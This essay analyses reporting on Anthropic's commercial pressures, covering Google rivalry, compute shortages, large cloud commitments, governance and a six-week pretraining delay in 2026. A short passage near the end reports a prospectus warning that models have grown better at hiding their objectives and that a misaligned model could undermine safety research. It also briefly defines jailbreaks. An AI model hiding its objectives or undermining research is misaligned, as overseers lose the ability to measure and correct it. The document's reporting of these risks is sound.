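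Palazzolo wrote on November 17, 2025 that Google had done "an impressive job of catching up" in conversational models, and two days later her newsletter's headline was "Google Unseats Anthropic With Gemini 3". Gemini 3 did not visibly slow Anthropic's sales, which more than doubled in the following quarter. Google's main advantage may be money. In June 2026 Axios warned that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting, particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. Google also sells Claude through its cloud and owns a stake in Anthropic, so it benefits when Anthropic does well.

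On May 12, 2026, Palazzolo and Katie Roof reported in The Information that Anthropic was in advanced talks to buy Stainless for at least $300 million. They cited one person with knowledge of the deal. Stainless sells software that helps developers and AI agents connect to models, and its customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the next morning's AI Agenda, their colleague Laura Mandaro asked whether Anthropic was about to take out a supplier to its archrival.

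The price was less than three days' revenue for Anthropic at the pace it disclosed that month. OpenAI and Google could presumably build or buy a replacement for Stainless, so losing it would probably have been only a nuisance. But they would have had to choose between replacing it and relying on a competitor for the software their customers use to reach their models. Cursor already faced a similar choice with Claude.

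By autumn, all three companies were releasing models so quickly that it was hard to say who was ahead. Palazzolo reported in October 2026 that they had released more than a dozen models in the previous month, and that Anthropic was preparing another model with better reasoning and intuition. Fast releases give customers more reasons to switch, as the bear case assumed, but also give Anthropic frequent chances to win them back.

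## What does the coverage show about commercial pressure on a company known for safety?

In the first week of AI Agenda, Palazzolo wrote about Anthropic's dependence on Google, a competitor. Dario Amodei testified at a Senate hearing on AI on July 25, 2023, and the next morning The Information ran her article "Capitol Hill Stumps Anthropic on its Google Relationship". She contrasted the hearing with ones where politicians had done poorly, such as when Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could stay free and Zuckerberg replied that it ran ads.

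Google was both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor, which is awkward for a company that wants to be more cautious than its competitors. The relationship has since grown a great deal. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that by November 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, up from the $114.5 billion it had stated a week earlier.

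Around August 2025, Palazzolo wrote an issue headlined "The Cult of Anthropic", which The Information lists on her profile page. The article is for subscribers only, and its headline could fit either praise or criticism of a devoted staff, so the headline isn't evidence of what she thinks of the company's culture.

### The April shortage

The April 7, 2026 issue, "Anthropic's Compute Crunch Strikes Again", is more informative. The previous Friday, Anthropic had told customers that they could no longer use their Claude subscriptions to run outside tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and would have to buy extra capacity. "Developers weren't happy," Palazzolo wrote in The Information. In the same few paragraphs, she calculated that the company's revenue pace had grown 58% since the end of February.

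A subscription costs the same each month however much of the allowance a customer uses. Someone chatting with Claude sends at most a message every minute or so, but an agent can send requests all day, so a subscriber who connects one uses far more computing for the same fee. If Anthropic had servers to spare, this would only have reduced its margin. When servers are scarce, the agent's requests also compete with other customers' requests.

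Anthropic was short of computing capacity partly because it had been careful with money. At a conference in December 2025, Amodei explained that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. If it orders too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Taken literally, this means demand should exceed the plan about nine times out of ten. In April, revenue had already reached the pace the company had projected internally for December.

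Two weeks after the newsletter, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity. Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Amazon's investment could therefore fund up to a quarter of Anthropic's commitment.

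### Contracts that require more sales

Anthropic's spending commitments have grown quickly. The draft prospectus in September listed at least $518 billion of spending over a decade with six partners, and Dina wrote that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of it or would owe the money regardless of usage. The November 2 amendment put the total at $895.4 billion, and the November 10 amendment raised it to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045. The September and November totals cover different contracts and years, so the increase of about $380 billion doesn't measure new commitments. Anthropic can cancel most of its agreements with Elon Musk's xAI, which could be worth up to $84.5 billion.

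The early payments matter most for now. EconoTimes reported that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The first figure is slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue pace in the third quarter. The second averages about $106 billion a year, so revenue would have to rise by more than half to cover these payments alone, excluding salaries.

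In June 2026, Anthropic's customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services, little more than 1% of what the company has since promised its suppliers. Kahn (2026), writing with Sebastian Herrera in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, explained that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave at short notice. Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap between its customers' commitments and its own by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with minimum spending.

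Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." The shortage Palazzolo described in April led to contracts that oblige the company to keep selling. Before signing them, Anthropic could have grown more slowly and spent less, but slower growth now would leave most of the bill unchanged.

Anthropic does have time. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand in October, and the share listing and accompanying private sale raised more than $100 billion more. Together, these sums would cover more than half of the commitments through 2030 without any sales revenue.

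### What the newsletter leaves out

Palazzolo described the strain on servers and the complaints from customers, but the public parts of her coverage contain little about safety research, decisions on whether to release a model, or who controls the company. Her early headlines covered coding assistants, scarce chips and Google's plans. The closest to safety was half of a headline from July 31, 2023, "A Week of LLM Jailbreaks". (A jailbreak is a trick that gets a chatbot to break its own rules.) When she covers research, she seems mostly interested in what models will be able to do. After one major AI conference, for example, she wrote about the new approaches researchers think they need to reach artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work.

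The free text of Palazzolo's April newsletter covers only the OpenClaw users, which limits what it can show about commercial pressure. A company can use its chips to serve customers, train new models or run safety experiments, so in a shortage at least one of these gets less computing than it needs. Whether Anthropic's safety researchers lost any computing that spring matters more here than whether OpenClaw users had to pay.

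AI Agenda did cover the safety debate. In September 2026, Holmes wrote that Anthropic's call to slow AI development had dominated the news and drawn similar calls from the leaders of OpenAI and Microsoft, with "subtle disagreement" from Zuckerberg. Under a headline about whether Anthropic was making Claude too human to control, Holmes also reported a warning from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's model development. Suleyman isn't a neutral critic, since Microsoft both competes with Anthropic and sells Claude. Still, the issue is about how a company builds its model, which rarely comes up in Palazzolo's stories about revenue and customers. The two reporters may have divided the work, in which case someone who reads only Palazzolo's stories will get a narrower view of Anthropic than a regular reader of the newsletter.

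### How sales could help safety

Anthropic argues that commercial success serves its mission. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". If a successful company publishes its safety methods, others can adopt them. If a responsible practice helps it attract good researchers, competitors have a reason to copy it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He admits that this approach works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

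Sales and investment also pay for research. Anthropic (2026) listed research on safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as the first use of the $65 billion it raised in May 2026, ahead of more computing and new products, but gave no amounts. It spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of the year, four times what it spent on serving customers, but that figure doesn't show how much went to safety.

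Anthropic's dispute with the US government is better evidence. The company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. The courts have since split over the designation. Anthropic's revenue pace still more than tripled between February and May. A company with many private customers could afford to refuse a government, but a small research group living on federal contracts probably could not.

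The coverage also shows signs that Anthropic has influenced others. Anthropic agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access, and the White House later recommended similar steps to the industry. Amodei himself cites this, but the order of events doesn't prove that Anthropic's decision led to the recommendation. The calls from OpenAI and Microsoft that Holmes described also came after Anthropic's.

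Anthropic has lost influence among some of its oldest allies. On the day of its listing, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit in September. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, as saying that the company is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Anthropic replied that it remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the center.

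### How sales could get in the way

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make AI's risks more acute, though he said Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit".

Mowshowitz read the prospectus and thought Anthropic was playing down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also thought that, apart from the embedded evaluators, it would slow down only if the whole industry did. He described its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and wrote that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Amodei wants the law to slow down the same process. He could sincerely want a limit that binds everyone and still race without one, but then Anthropic's caution would depend heavily on its competitors.

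In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" reach the point at which AI dramatically accelerates progress, as defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safety measures to what its models can do. Rijo explained that reaching that point could trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and the company warned investors that a misaligned model could undermine that work. It also said that its ability to measure alignment "may decline" because models have become better at hiding their objectives.

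Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies, Nolan reported. For the first half alone, that would be about $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. To its credit, the company looked for violators, even though it gives up sales whenever it finds one.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company describes harms mainly as costs to itself, though a prospectus is meant to do that. His stronger objection was that Anthropic's public benefit disclosures describe its efforts but not their results, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it is balancing profit against its purpose as the law requires.

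### Who could make it speed up or slow down

Ordinary shareholders have little formal power over Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally choose most of the directors, and a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. So investors can't simply vote out a chief executive who delays a product. But they can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduce the value of employees' equity.

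The Trust is a weaker check than it appears because, as Mowshowitz noted, the founders and employees together can overrule it. He thought it looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The arrangement does more to protect the founders from impatient investors than to protect the public from a mistake by the founders.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that many employees had joined for its safety mission, and that morale could fall and people could leave if they came to feel the company was not living up to its values. Because Anthropic depends on scarce researchers, this gives it a commercial reason to be careful. But it had about 5,300 employees by September 2026, and former staff told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew. People who join a company worth over a trillion dollars may care less about the mission than the first few dozen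 employees did, and those who care most may be the first to resign, as Coxon did.

### The six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the announcement as a follow-up to Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Amodei said that the company wanted to improve the model's security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

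The six-week delay counts against the view that Anthropic would never slow down alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Amodei also described a modest slowdown on listing day, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. He said Anthropic used to drive at 60 miles an hour and could now do 200, but might choose 90, which is still 50% faster than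 before.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be odd if the delay were only for show.

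The delay probably cost little revenue in the short run. Anthropic's contracts require it to pay for computing whether or not it trains a model, and six weeks of the coming year's commitments come to about $8 billion. But a company short of servers can use idle training capacity to serve paying customers, at least where the chips suit both jobs. The pause in releases could cost more, because customers may switch to a competitor's newer model.

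Anthropic also set itself a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, which is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes requiring of everyone by law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed this from Reuters, along with the news that the shares were up about 8% that morning. The shares had already been rising, so the increase is little evidence of what investors thought of the delay, though investors evidently didn't panic.

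Anthropic made these decisions while it had record cash and rapidly growing sales. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggested that investors apply a harder test by asking whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target. Anthropic has had one quarter of slower growth since it became this large, and its revenue still rose 47% that quarter.
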